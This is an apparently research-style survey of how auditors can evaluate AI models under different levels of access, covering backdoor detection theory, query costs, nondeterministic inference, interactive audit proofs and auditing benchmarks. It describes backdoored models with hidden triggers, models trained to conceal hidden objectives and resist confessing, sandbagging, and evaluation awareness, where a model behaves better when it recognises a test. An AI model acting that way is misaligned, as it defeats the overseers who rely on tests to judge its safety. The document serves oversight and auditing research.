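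Each submitted string is uniformly random, so the chance that the model gets either one wrong is at most $2\varepsilon$, even if $x$ itself is a trigger. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error is at most 0.2%, and taking a majority vote over several choices of $r$ reduces it further. The guarantee depends on the task's structure, not on the model, which the trainer controls. No structure this simple is known for a language model's task.

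A customer can also block backdoors that rely on tampered random numbers by supplying the numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes far more work than the training itself. This approach is also much harder to apply when the customer depends on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power.

### Behaviour that enters through the training data

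Unlike an adversarial cryptographer, an ordinary developer doesn't choose weights or random numbers to conceal a secret, and most of what their model does comes from the training data. An outsider who contributes to that data may try to plant a backdoor, but Kaneko proves in a preprint that this method cannot give the attacker a cryptographic advantage.

The theorem covers attackers who affect training only by labelling examples according to a secret rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. If training on these examples produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs, then the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, training cannot install it.

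Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. One secret rule made a list a trigger if the number in a certain position was at least 512. The other made it a trigger if a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attackers trained on 10,000 triggers, and the defenders had the same number of labelled examples.

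| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50%. On the lists used in training, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% under the weighted-sum rule, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. This failure of gradient-based training also suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic concealment by accident, although the theorem does not prove this.

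The defender still has to find triggers. The proof uses only labelled examples and the training procedure, so the weights matter mainly for finding those examples. In another experiment, the trigger was a prompt containing all of $k$ secret strings. The defender used the model's weights to search for likely triggers, then ran the model to label them. For $k$ up to 2, this defender needed no more examples than one given the true labels. For $k$ from 3 to 8, it needed roughly three times as many. At $k=10$, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A trigger rare enough to escape testing can therefore remain undiscovered even if its rule is easy to learn.

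Kaneko also notes that every known cryptographic backdoor gets into the model by some means other than labels. For example, Andis Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote one directly into a transformer's weights. Access to the training records, a form of outside-the-box access, could help an auditor judge whether anyone had the opportunity to do this.

### Samples, queries and code

All these results depend on the kind of access the auditor has. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines levels of access for auditing models that predict probabilities, such as a patient's chance of surviving five years. In this example, a medical board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes simulated from the model's predictions. The model passes if, for each of the board's tests, the rates of positive results on real and simulated outcomes differ by at most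 $\varepsilon$.

At the lowest level of access, the board sees only files and outcomes. With sample access, it also sees the model's prediction for each patient in the files. With oracle access, it can ask for predictions about any patient, including invented ones. With code access, it can read the program. Srivastava applies the last three levels to passive, adaptive and white-box evaluators, respectively.

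A model can pass the board's tests without giving the true probabilities. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell which are which. A model that gives every patient a one-half probability of survival passes, because the board cannot show that it is wrong.

The table sorts the hardness results by level of access.

| Access | What is free | What remains hard | Assumption |
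|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | Past inputs and predictions | Refuting certain models only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as large as the auditor's tests (Dwork and colleagues) | None |
| Oracle | Computation between queries | Hitting a randomly placed trigger set of probability $p$, which takes about $1/p$ queries | None |
| Oracle | Any feasible number of queries | Reconstructing the source code of certain programs (Barak and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
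| Code | Outputs, gradients and edits, within the available computing time | Deciding whether a ReLU network has a failure | P ≠ NP |
| Code | As above | Finding a uniform group in a graph (Komargodski and colleagues) | Collision-resistant hash functions exist |
| Code | As above | Finding a trigger for certain planted backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues) | One-way functions exist |
| Code | As above | Detecting a backdoor in a random-feature network (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Certain lattice problems are hard |

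The first row comes from a theorem about how complicated a model must be to pass. Let $s$ be the size of the board's tests. With sample access, some model of size on the order of $s/\varepsilon^2$ passes, however complicated the true probabilities are. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 100 times the size of the tests, ignoring constants.

An audit with oracle access is much harder to pass. If each test makes at most $q$ queries, the smallest passing model that Dwork and colleagues can guarantee has size $s\cdot q^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. They also prove that, under plausible complexity assumptions, no bound polynomial in $s$ and $1/\varepsilon$ is possible. So for any such bound, there are situations in which every model within it fails some oracle test, although a small model can always pass the sample tests. They conclude that auditors of risk-prediction tools, such as those used in courts,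 should have at least oracle access and not just records of past predictions. The same lower bound holds for code access, so it supports letting auditors choose their own inputs but gives no reason to also grant them the code.

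## Where queries to language models depart from the theory

The theory assumes that an oracle gives exact answers about one fixed function and that every query requires the same resources. Language model interfaces rarely meet any of these conditions. Some of the differences make evaluation harder than the theory's bounds suggest, and others make it easier.

### Sampled answers

A search for failures repeatedly compares two prompts and keeps the one more likely to produce a failure. With a value oracle that returns the probability of failure, each comparison takes two queries. Most interfaces instead return one reply drawn at random, from which the evaluator learns only whether that reply was a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists, the evaluator needs about
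$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$
replies to each prompt. For probabilities of 10% and 11%, the evaluator needs about 14,700 replies per prompt, or 29,500 in all.

Query lower bounds proved for exact values still hold when the model returns sampled text. An evaluator who knew the exact probability of every reply could sample replies without further queries, so sampled text can't be more informative. Upper bounds don't carry over, because an algorithm that relies on exact values may need thousands of samples to estimate each one.

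Some interfaces also return log-probabilities for the most likely next tokens. If a single token, such as "yes" or "no", determines whether the reply is a failure, two calls can again give the difference. For longer replies, the probability of any one reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, but the probability of failure is a sum over every harmful reply, and there are far too many to list.

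Log-probabilities can still make evaluation much more efficient. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect whether a provider has changed a model. The method sends the prompt "x", requests one token of output, and compares the average log-probabilities from two periods. The paper compares this method with two that use only the text of replies, testing them on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The table's detection score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different from the original than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

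| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

The margins of error for the top two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probabilities over the algebra questions is their lower cost. Log-probabilities were also much more sensitive to the removal of weights. They reliably revealed the loss of one weight in 1,024, whereas the algebra questions reliably revealed a loss only when it reached one in 16, and the text comparison only at one in two. However, Chauvin and colleagues reached 710 endpoints (addresses that serve a particular model) through the gateway OpenRouter, and only 23% of them returned log-probabilities.

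### Different answers at temperature zero

The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test of this on an open model with 235 billion parameters. A thousand requests to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

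The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The reply to one user therefore depends on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order, all thousand replies were identical. On a smaller model, this change raised the time for a thousand requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

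*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that replies at temperature zero can also change with the number and version of the graphics processors. According to the same paper, the problem is worst in reasoning models, because a small difference early in a long chain of thought can change what follows. Fixing the random seed does not solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the random choice of tokens, while the numerical differences come from how the server computes the probabilities.

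*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures the effect on the probabilities themselves and finds it negligible near 0 and 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This is because when rounding shifts a token's score by a small amount $\Delta$ relative to the others, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\Delta$, which is $0.25\Delta$ at $p=0.5$ but only $0.001\Delta$ at $p=0.001$. The relative change for a rare token is about $\Delta$, so a shift of 0.05 changes a one-in-a-million probability by about 5%, which is small compared with the errors of estimates from samples.

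Other users' requests act as an extra input that the evaluator neither chooses nor sees. Averaging over repeated calls removes most of the resulting noise, but exact-value algorithms that depend on tiny differences between answers still fail.

### Prompts made of tokens

The theorems on gradients assume that the evaluator can change an input by any small amount, but a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the score $f$ has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Moving a short way along the gradient usually leads to an embedding that belongs to no token. The evaluator can therefore use the gradient only to estimate how the score would change if another token $w$ replaced a token $v$:
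$$f(w)-f(v)\approx (e_w-e_v)\cdot\nabla f,$$
where $e_v$ and $e_w$ are the embeddings and $\nabla f$ is the gradient at $e_v$.

If $f$ is $L$-smooth, this prediction can be wrong by as much as $\tfrac{L}{2}\|e_w-e_v\|^2$. On an image, the evaluator could reduce this error by taking a smaller step, but the distance between two tokens is fixed. Suppose the score along the line from $e_v$ to $e_w$ is $t-2t^2$, with $t=0$ at the old token and $t=1$ at the new one. The slope at $t=0$ is 1, so the gradient predicts a rise of 1, but the score falls by 1. The guarantee that gradient ascent reaches a nearly flat point therefore does not apply to prompts.

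The gradient is still a fast way to find promising token replacements. A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 allows about two million single-token replacements, and testing them all would take a run for each. *AutoPrompt* (2020), an early method for writing prompts automatically, predicts the effect of replacing a given token with every word in the vocabulary, using roughly the computation of one run and one backward pass. It then needs $k$ more runs to test the $k$ most promising replacements, so even this white-box method makes most of its queries for values.

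How much the gradient reduces the number of runs depends on how good its suggestions are. If a fraction $q$ of all replacements would improve the score, random trials find one after $1/q$ runs on average. If a fraction $q'$ of the gradient's suggestions would improve it, random trials among those take $1/q'$ runs on average. The reduction is therefore a factor of $q'/q$. This has no fixed relation to the factor of $d$ for continuous inputs, and could even be less than 1. *ADAPT* (2026), on finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model, treats the link between the gradient and a replacement's real effect as an assumption.

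Evaluators with black-box access also lose the methods for estimating a gradient from outputs, because these compare the scores of two inputs that are very close together, and text has no such inputs. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), on reconstructing the prompt behind an image, points out that a random point near a token's embedding often has that same token as its nearest neighbour, so rounding it back to text changes nothing. The paper's random search instead swaps whole tokens and keeps the best result. The paper also cites Maksym Andriushchenko's suggestion that random search can do well enough in many settings given enough time.

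Measuring how much the gradient helps requires similar searches with and without it. *TROPT* (2026) makes this possible with a controlled comparison of 14 methods, including gradient-based searches, gradient-free variants of them and plain random search. With 45 runs per method on each model, two success rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation, so results from a single model can show only a large advantage. In the experiments on rare outputs described earlier, gradients helped to find many rare tokens but often not the rarest.

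The continuous theory does not reliably estimate how much gradients help when inputs are text. The lower bound for randomly placed trigger sets still applies, because its proof requires only a finite list of inputs.

### Queries of unequal cost

Query complexity counts a one-word prompt as one query and an agent run that lasts a working day as one query too. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, sending "x" and receiving one token costs about $0.000016. An agent run that writes a million tokens costs at least $12, or about 740,000 times as much.

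Longer runs also contain more chances to fail. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of being harmful. About 1% of runs then contain a harmful action, so 300 runs give a 95% chance of seeing one. Testing actions one at a time would take 300,000 queries to reach the same chance. If each run counts as one query, testing full runs takes a thousandth as many queries, but both methods examine 300,000 actions.

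Time can be a tighter limit than money. If each of the 3,000 tests for a one-in-a-thousand failure is an eight-hour agent run, an evaluator with one week must keep 143 runs going at all times. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. They add that rate limits on public interfaces may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. At ten requests a minute, the 29,500 replies needed to compare two prompts would take about two days.

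Random tests can all run at the same time, but each step of an adaptive search has to wait for the result of the previous one. If each step takes eight hours, a search of 200 steps takes 67 days, however many machines the evaluator has. When queries are slow and there is a deadline, an evaluator may do better with a method that uses more queries in fewer rounds.

The number of queries doesn't include the work of grading the transcripts. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each transcript, 3,000 transcripts take 500 hours. Suppose an automatic grader catches only half of the failures and flags 2% of all transcripts. The evaluator then needs 6,000 runs for the same chance of catching a failure, but people have to read only the 120 flagged transcripts, which takes 20 hours. Total spending on queries and grading may still be much lower.

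### Filters and silent updates

The system behind an interface often has several parts. A filter may block harmful replies, and the provider may send some requests to a different model. Suppose the model fails on 1% of inputs and a filter stops 99% of those failures. Users then see a failure on one input in 10,000, and an evaluator who tests the whole system needs about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the evaluator can switch the filter off, about 300 queries give the same chance of finding a failure of the model. Submitting another 300 harmful texts directly to the filter gives the same chance of finding one that it misses, provided that the texts resemble the model's own failures. Control over the filter therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of 50 without revealing the model's weights.

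Charnock and colleagues list both kinds of control among the possible forms of access. They also warn that a model can change significantly during a pre-release evaluation, so the version the evaluator tested may differ from the one the developer releases.

Models also change after release. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody confirmed the changes; two providers did not reply to questions and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it flagged only large shifts.

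At that rate, an evaluation lasting a week has a 1.6% chance of including such a change, and one lasting four weeks has a 6.4% chance. If the evaluator doesn't notice the change, the results combine answers from two different functions. Suppose a model passes 3,000 random tests, but the provider replaced it halfway through. Only 1,500 of the passes come from the current model, so the lowest failure rate the evaluator can rule out at 95% confidence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

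Monitoring helps only if the provider treats the monitor's requests like any other requests. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider could recognise the prompt "x" and return stored answers. Cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular reply would be harder to evade, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one such system needs several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

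### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model rarely deceived in Apollo's tests, but this could have been because it recognised them as tests.

A model like this is still a function of its input, since the signs of a test are part of the input, so the bounds for fixed functions still apply. But a sample of test-like inputs gives the wrong average for real use. Suppose a model fails on 1% of the inputs it treats as real and never on those it treats as tests. It treats 98% of tests and 10% of real inputs as tests. The failure rate is then 0.02% in testing and 0.9% in use, 45 times higher. The model has a 55% chance of passing all 3,000 tests in a random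 sample. If it does, the usual calculation would rule out a failure rate above 0.1%, which is correct for the tests but wrong for real use.

This is a natural version of Srivastava's case in which triggers are rare in testing and common in deployment. More tests of the same kind don't help much, because the measured rate converges to 0.02%. If the evaluator can replay complete inputs from real use, including system prompts and any tool results, the model cannot distinguish the replay from the original. In this example, 330 such inputs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

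An evaluator can also add or remove signs of a test and compare the results, although the signs that people notice may not be the ones that affect the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full transcripts from the developer's own tests can help outsiders distinguish good behaviour from evaluation awareness. No choice of prompts can reveal the difference in behaviour if the cue is in a part of the input that the evaluator does not control, such as a system prompt that the provider adds only for ordinary customers.

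### Letting the owner do most of the work

The bounds so far assume that the evaluator runs every test. A model's owner usually has more computing power than the auditor and a reason to want a certificate, but the auditor may not trust the owner's figures. An interactive proof lets an auditor check a claim by questioning an untrusted party. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies this idea to statistical claims about a model, such as its failure rate.

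Suppose the owner claims that the failure rate is $\sigma$. The audit should nearly always accept if this is within $\varepsilon_c$ of the true rate, and nearly always reject if it is off by more than $\varepsilon_f$. The gap $g=\varepsilon_f-\varepsilon_c$ is the width of the range in between, where either verdict is acceptable. A simple version of the audit works as follows:

1. The auditor draws on the order of $1/g^2$ random inputs and sends them to the owner.
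2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports each result.
3. The auditor checks that the reported average is close to $\sigma$.
4. The auditor picks on the order of $1/g$ of the inputs at random, runs the model on those and compares the results with the report.

The owner must report every result before learning which ones the auditor will check. If the claim is false and the sample is representative, the owner can make the average match the claim only by misreporting many results. Allowing for a sampling error of $g/4$, the share of false reports must be more than $g/2$, so $6/g$ random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a false report.

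For $g=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 11,800 evaluations for the owner, and the auditor makes 120. An auditor working alone would need about 2,950. For $g=0.01$, the owner makes about 295,000 evaluations and the auditor 600, compared with 73,800 for an auditor alone. The total number of evaluations increases, but the number the auditor makes falls from order $1/g^2$ to order $1/g$.

The auditor needs only black-box access to the model. What else the auditor needs depends on whether the inputs come from real use or from a public generator that turns random numbers into test inputs. Couteau and colleagues call the use of a generator grey-box sampling, although it doesn't involve seeing inside the model.

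| | Inputs from real use | Inputs from a public generator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs the auditor must obtain | Order $1/g^2$ fresh samples | Order $1/g$ calls to the generator |
| Auditor's evaluations | Order $1/g$ | Order $1/g$ |
| Owner's evaluations | Order $1/g^2$ | Order $1/g^2$ |

Couteau and colleagues prove that interaction cannot reduce the number of fresh real samples below order $1/g^2$, unless the rate is close to 0 or 1. With a generator, the auditor can send a short seed that defines the whole sample and generate only the inputs it checks. Their full protocol also shortens the owner's report. The owner states only the total number of failures, then splits it into totals for two halves of the sample. The auditor picks one half at random, and they repeat the split until one input remains, which the auditor evaluates.

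The generator also lets many auditors share the owner's work. If the seed comes from a public lottery held after the owner has fixed the model, the owner can evaluate the sample once, and each auditor can then make its own secret checks. The resulting certificate covers only the generated inputs. If the probability of every event differs by at most $\tau$ between generated and real inputs, the overall failure rate is off by at most $\tau$, but the rate for a small group can be off by much more. For a group that makes up 10% of the generated inputs and $\tau=0.02$, the guaranteed limit on the error is 50 percentage points.

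Disagreement over grading can make an audit impossible. Suppose the owner's and auditor's graders disagree on at most a fraction $\kappa$ of inputs. The protocol works only if $g>2\kappa$, and the auditor needs on the order of $g/(g-2\kappa)^2$ evaluations. With $g=0.05$ and $\kappa=0.02$, that is 25 times as many as without disagreement. At the same $g$, if the graders may disagree on more than 2.5% of inputs, no protocol can verify the claim, however many evaluations both sides make.

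Interactive proofs do not make rare failures easier to rule out. Distinguishing a failure rate of zero from one of $\varepsilon$ requires a gap of at most $\varepsilon$, so the auditor still makes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ evaluations. Random testing without the owner's help takes about $3/\varepsilon$. The protocols reduce the number of evaluations when the rate being measured is not close to 0 or 1. They also assume that the owner does not change the model after learning the test inputs.

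### Evaluators who know more than the class

A worst-case bound assumes the evaluator knows nothing about a model beyond its class of functions. Charnock and colleagues argue that knowing what share of the training data is hazardous would help evaluators predict what a model has learned and design targeted tests.

A correct hint can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose one input in a million is a trigger, and all the triggers concern a topic that makes up one input in 10,000. Then 1% of inputs on that topic are triggers. An evaluator given the topic as a hint needs about 300 random tests on it for a 95% chance of finding a trigger, compared with about 3 million random tests across all inputs.

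To limit the number of extra tests needed if the hint is wrong, the evaluator can alternate between tests on the topic and tests on random inputs. This takes at most about 600 tests if the hint is right and at most about 6 million if it is wrong, which is twice as many as without the hint.

An evaluator can get hints from the language model itself by asking in which situations it would break a rule, or by reading its reasoning where the developer makes that available. Charnock and colleagues report that reasoning traces can help distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. In the oracle model, an answer contains information only about the queried point or its immediate surroundings. A reply that accurately describes what the language model would do on other inputs breaks this condition and could replace millions of tests.

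Models' descriptions of themselves are often inaccurate, as Casper and colleagues noted. This is a minor problem when searching for failures, because the evaluator can test each failure the model suggests, and a false suggestion wastes only a few queries. A model's statement that it has no triggers is much weaker evidence. If an unsafe model gives the same description of itself as a safe one would, that description provides no information, and the trigger-set bound applies in full.

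## The access evaluators get and what comparisons of access have found

Evaluators can make only the kinds of query that a developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators of leading models have the same access as ordinary customers. A few organisations get more access, including the US and UK governments' testing institutes and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. Even they rarely get a model more than a few weeks before its release.

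### What outside evaluators receive

As far as Brundage and colleagues knew, the deeper arrangements had given evaluators at most an interface to the model, versions trained without the usual refusals, reasoning traces, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Charnock and colleagues, also writing in January 2026, report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model. So as far as either group knew, no outside evaluator of a closed model had ever had the access that the bounds for gradient oracles assume.

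| What the evaluator gets | Practice by January 2026 | Nearest oracle | What that oracle leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text replies through a rate-limited interface | Most outside evaluators | Value oracle with random noise | Waiting time, filters and changes to the model |
| Versions without refusals or filters | A few pilots | Value oracle for a different function | How the released system behaves |
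| Reasoning traces | A few pilots, some with only a fixed set of examples | Value oracle with a longer output | Hints in the trace about other inputs |
| Output probabilities | Companies have sometimes offered them | Value oracle with nearly exact values | Hidden tokens, and the chance of failure over a long reply |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Companies have sometimes offered it | Value oracle for a new function after each training run | How the new function relates to the old one |
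| Activations and gradients | None reported for closed models | Gradient oracle that also returns values | Activations, which the function does not determine, and the gaps between tokens |
| Weights, on the company's premises | Proposed | None, since the weights determine every output without a query | Computing time and the difficulty of understanding the weights |

The usual names for levels of access mean different things in different reports. Charnock and colleagues class reasoning traces as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues class them as grey-box. Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data is grey-box access in one report and outside-the-box access in the other. An audit report is therefore easier to interpret if it lists the operations the evaluator could perform than if it just says "grey-box".

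The interface can also be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe providers that switch to a weaker or compressed model without telling the evaluator, because their servers are overloaded. They also describe faults that appear only after hours of testing. Companies often decline to rule out training on the evaluator's questions, so a secret test may be safe to use only once.

Developers limit access partly to protect their models. Charnock and colleagues note that output probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, such as the width of its layers, and that gradients could help someone reconstruct its parameters. A developer can reduce these risks by running the evaluator's procedures on its own servers or by having the evaluator work on site. Both options take staff time, which is the other main reason companies refuse access.

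### Access and the strength of an audit's conclusions

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which link the confidence an audit can provide to the access its auditors have. The dates in the table are their January 2026 estimates of when each level might become feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | What an audit can detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning traces, token scores and control of the filters | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out | Already |
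| 2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems | Careless safety practice, selective reporting of results | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Years | White-box access to all models | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As above, with checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

At level 1, auditors largely accept the company's statements without verifying them, just as the oracle model assumes that the oracle's answers are correct. At level 2, they use statistical signatures to check that the model they examine is the one the company has deployed.

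Access to weights accounts for only part of the extra confidence at levels 3 and 4. Auditors at those levels can also inspect records of computing use, interview any relevant employee and monitor the company for years. Complete access to one model, including its gradients, does not let an auditor detect another model that the company has not disclosed.

### Law and voluntary commitments

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself and ask developers for access, which can include source code. The accompanying code of practice, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access, information and time. It allows the standard for what is appropriate to be best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

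Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as levels of access. They take best practice to mean black-box access before release, along with reasoning traces, control of the filters and the model versions with the fewest safeguards. The state of the art adds output probabilities, a choice of sampling method and fine-tuning. They place activations and gradients under "more innovative", so a developer could meet either of the lower standards without answering gradient queries. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently, and that meeting a lower standard may not be enough to comply.

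The code is more specific about time, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. At ten requests a minute around the clock, four weeks allow about 400,000 queries, compared with 100,000 in the single week that some evaluators have had. If every random test passes, an evaluator who can only sample replies can rule out failure rates above about 7 in a million at 95% confidence after four weeks, compared with 30 in a million after one.

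California's vetoed bill SB-1047 would have required third parties to assess safety, according to *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Its successor, SB-53, relies on the weaker requirements of disclosure and incident reports, though it still calls for companies to make claims about catastrophic risk.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. An embedded evaluator could have any of the kinds of access in the first table, so the effect on audits will depend on the terms.

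### Games with a hidden objective

In an ideal comparison of access, several auditors would have the same flawed model, background information and amount of time, and would differ only in their access to the model. The experimenters would also count the auditors' queries. None of the experiments so far does all of this.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training scored replies. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four succeeded.

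Seth and Sankarapu cite this game as evidence for interpretability tools, which auditors use to study a model's internal workings. They write that teams with these tools did much better than "the team denied data access". If that team also lacked the training data, as this wording suggests, the game cannot show whether the others won because of the weights or the data. Someone who can search the training data for signs of the objective may not need the weights. Only one team lacked that access, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result. The game shows only whether each team found one flaw, and doesn't measure how many queries the weights saved.

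Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. This is evidence that the output-based methods in that game failed, but better queries might have succeeded.

### A benchmark with 56 flawed models

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

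Each behaviour has four model versions. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. Within each pair, one version was trained mildly against confessing the behaviour, and the other was trained more strongly, with explicit penalties for confessing.

The auditor could chat with each model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool, so each success rate is based on 896 runs.

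Three of the tools require control over the raw text the model receives, but no access to its internals. With forced openings, the auditor writes the first words of the reply and the model continues it. With user messages, the model writes what a user might say next. With plain completion, the model continues a text without the usual chat formatting. Each tool came in two versions, one in which the auditor wrote the prompts and one in which a helper model generated a varied batch.

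| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three tools, with the auditor's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Forced openings, with a helper's prompts | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper's prompts | 53.2% |
| Plain completion, with a helper's prompts | 58.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The last row is one of five white-box tools. On average across the five, white-box access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and mildly trained against confessing. On models with the stronger training, it lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The tool for honesty did badly partly because it often made models confess to faults they did not have, so the auditor pursued false leads.

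The three tools that did best all had a helper model, and without it they were no better than ordinary chat. Three of the white-box tools used activations from the same 50 generic prompts each time, and a helper that chose prompts for them might have improved them too. These results therefore do not show that access to internals is worth less than access to outputs.

The experiment also doesn't measure whether white-box access saves queries. Its 25,000-token limit covered what the auditor wrote but not what the tools returned, so a single request to a helper could send the model many prompts that didn't count toward the limit. None of the five white-box tools used gradients to search for inputs, which is where the theory predicts an advantage.

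In one case, an output revealed something close to a trigger. When a model with the bias towards Anthropic's staff had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the auditor to test how the model treated employees of different companies, and the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour, perhaps because the generic prompts did not elicit it.

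The user messages helped because they resembled the model's training data. Plain completion probably helped for the same reason. It succeeded in over 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, and such a model has been trained to continue texts that describe its own flaw. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

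Information from the weights can also help an auditor decide where to look. By chatting with a version of the model trained on documents, the auditor found one hidden behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, in 1 of 16 runs. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can interpret. The tool showed features related to regulation, and the auditor then asked the model about AI policy. But forced openings and plain completion, when used with a helper's prompts, each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs without using activations.

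Sheshadri and colleagues caution that their training may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that arises naturally. They cite Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), who identified the topic of the training data better by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning than by prompting. An auditor needs both versions of the model to do this, so a comparison with someone who has only the final version's outputs mixes the benefit of activations with the benefit of a second model.

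All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often a tool flags a model without one. An auditor allowed ten guesses can also count as successful when nine are wrong.

### The same network with and without its weights

Liu and Yang (2026) came closer to varying access alone in *Computation, not weight access*. They trained small neural networks on simulated patients to predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could write code and run it in a calculator. In both the black-box and white-box conditions, the calculator held a function that returned the network's predictions. In the white-box condition, it also held the network's weights.

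One network was trained on records missing many deaths among women farmers over 65, so it underestimated their risk. The auditor found the affected group in all three white-box runs and all three black-box runs. On a network without this bias, the auditor raised one false alarm in three white-box runs and none in three black-box runs.

Some networks also contained a planted relationship, such as a laboratory value that raised the risk only above a threshold. The auditor recovered the relationship in all 39 runs with the calculator, including 12 black-box runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. These laboratory values had no medical meaning, so knowledge of medicine could not have helped.

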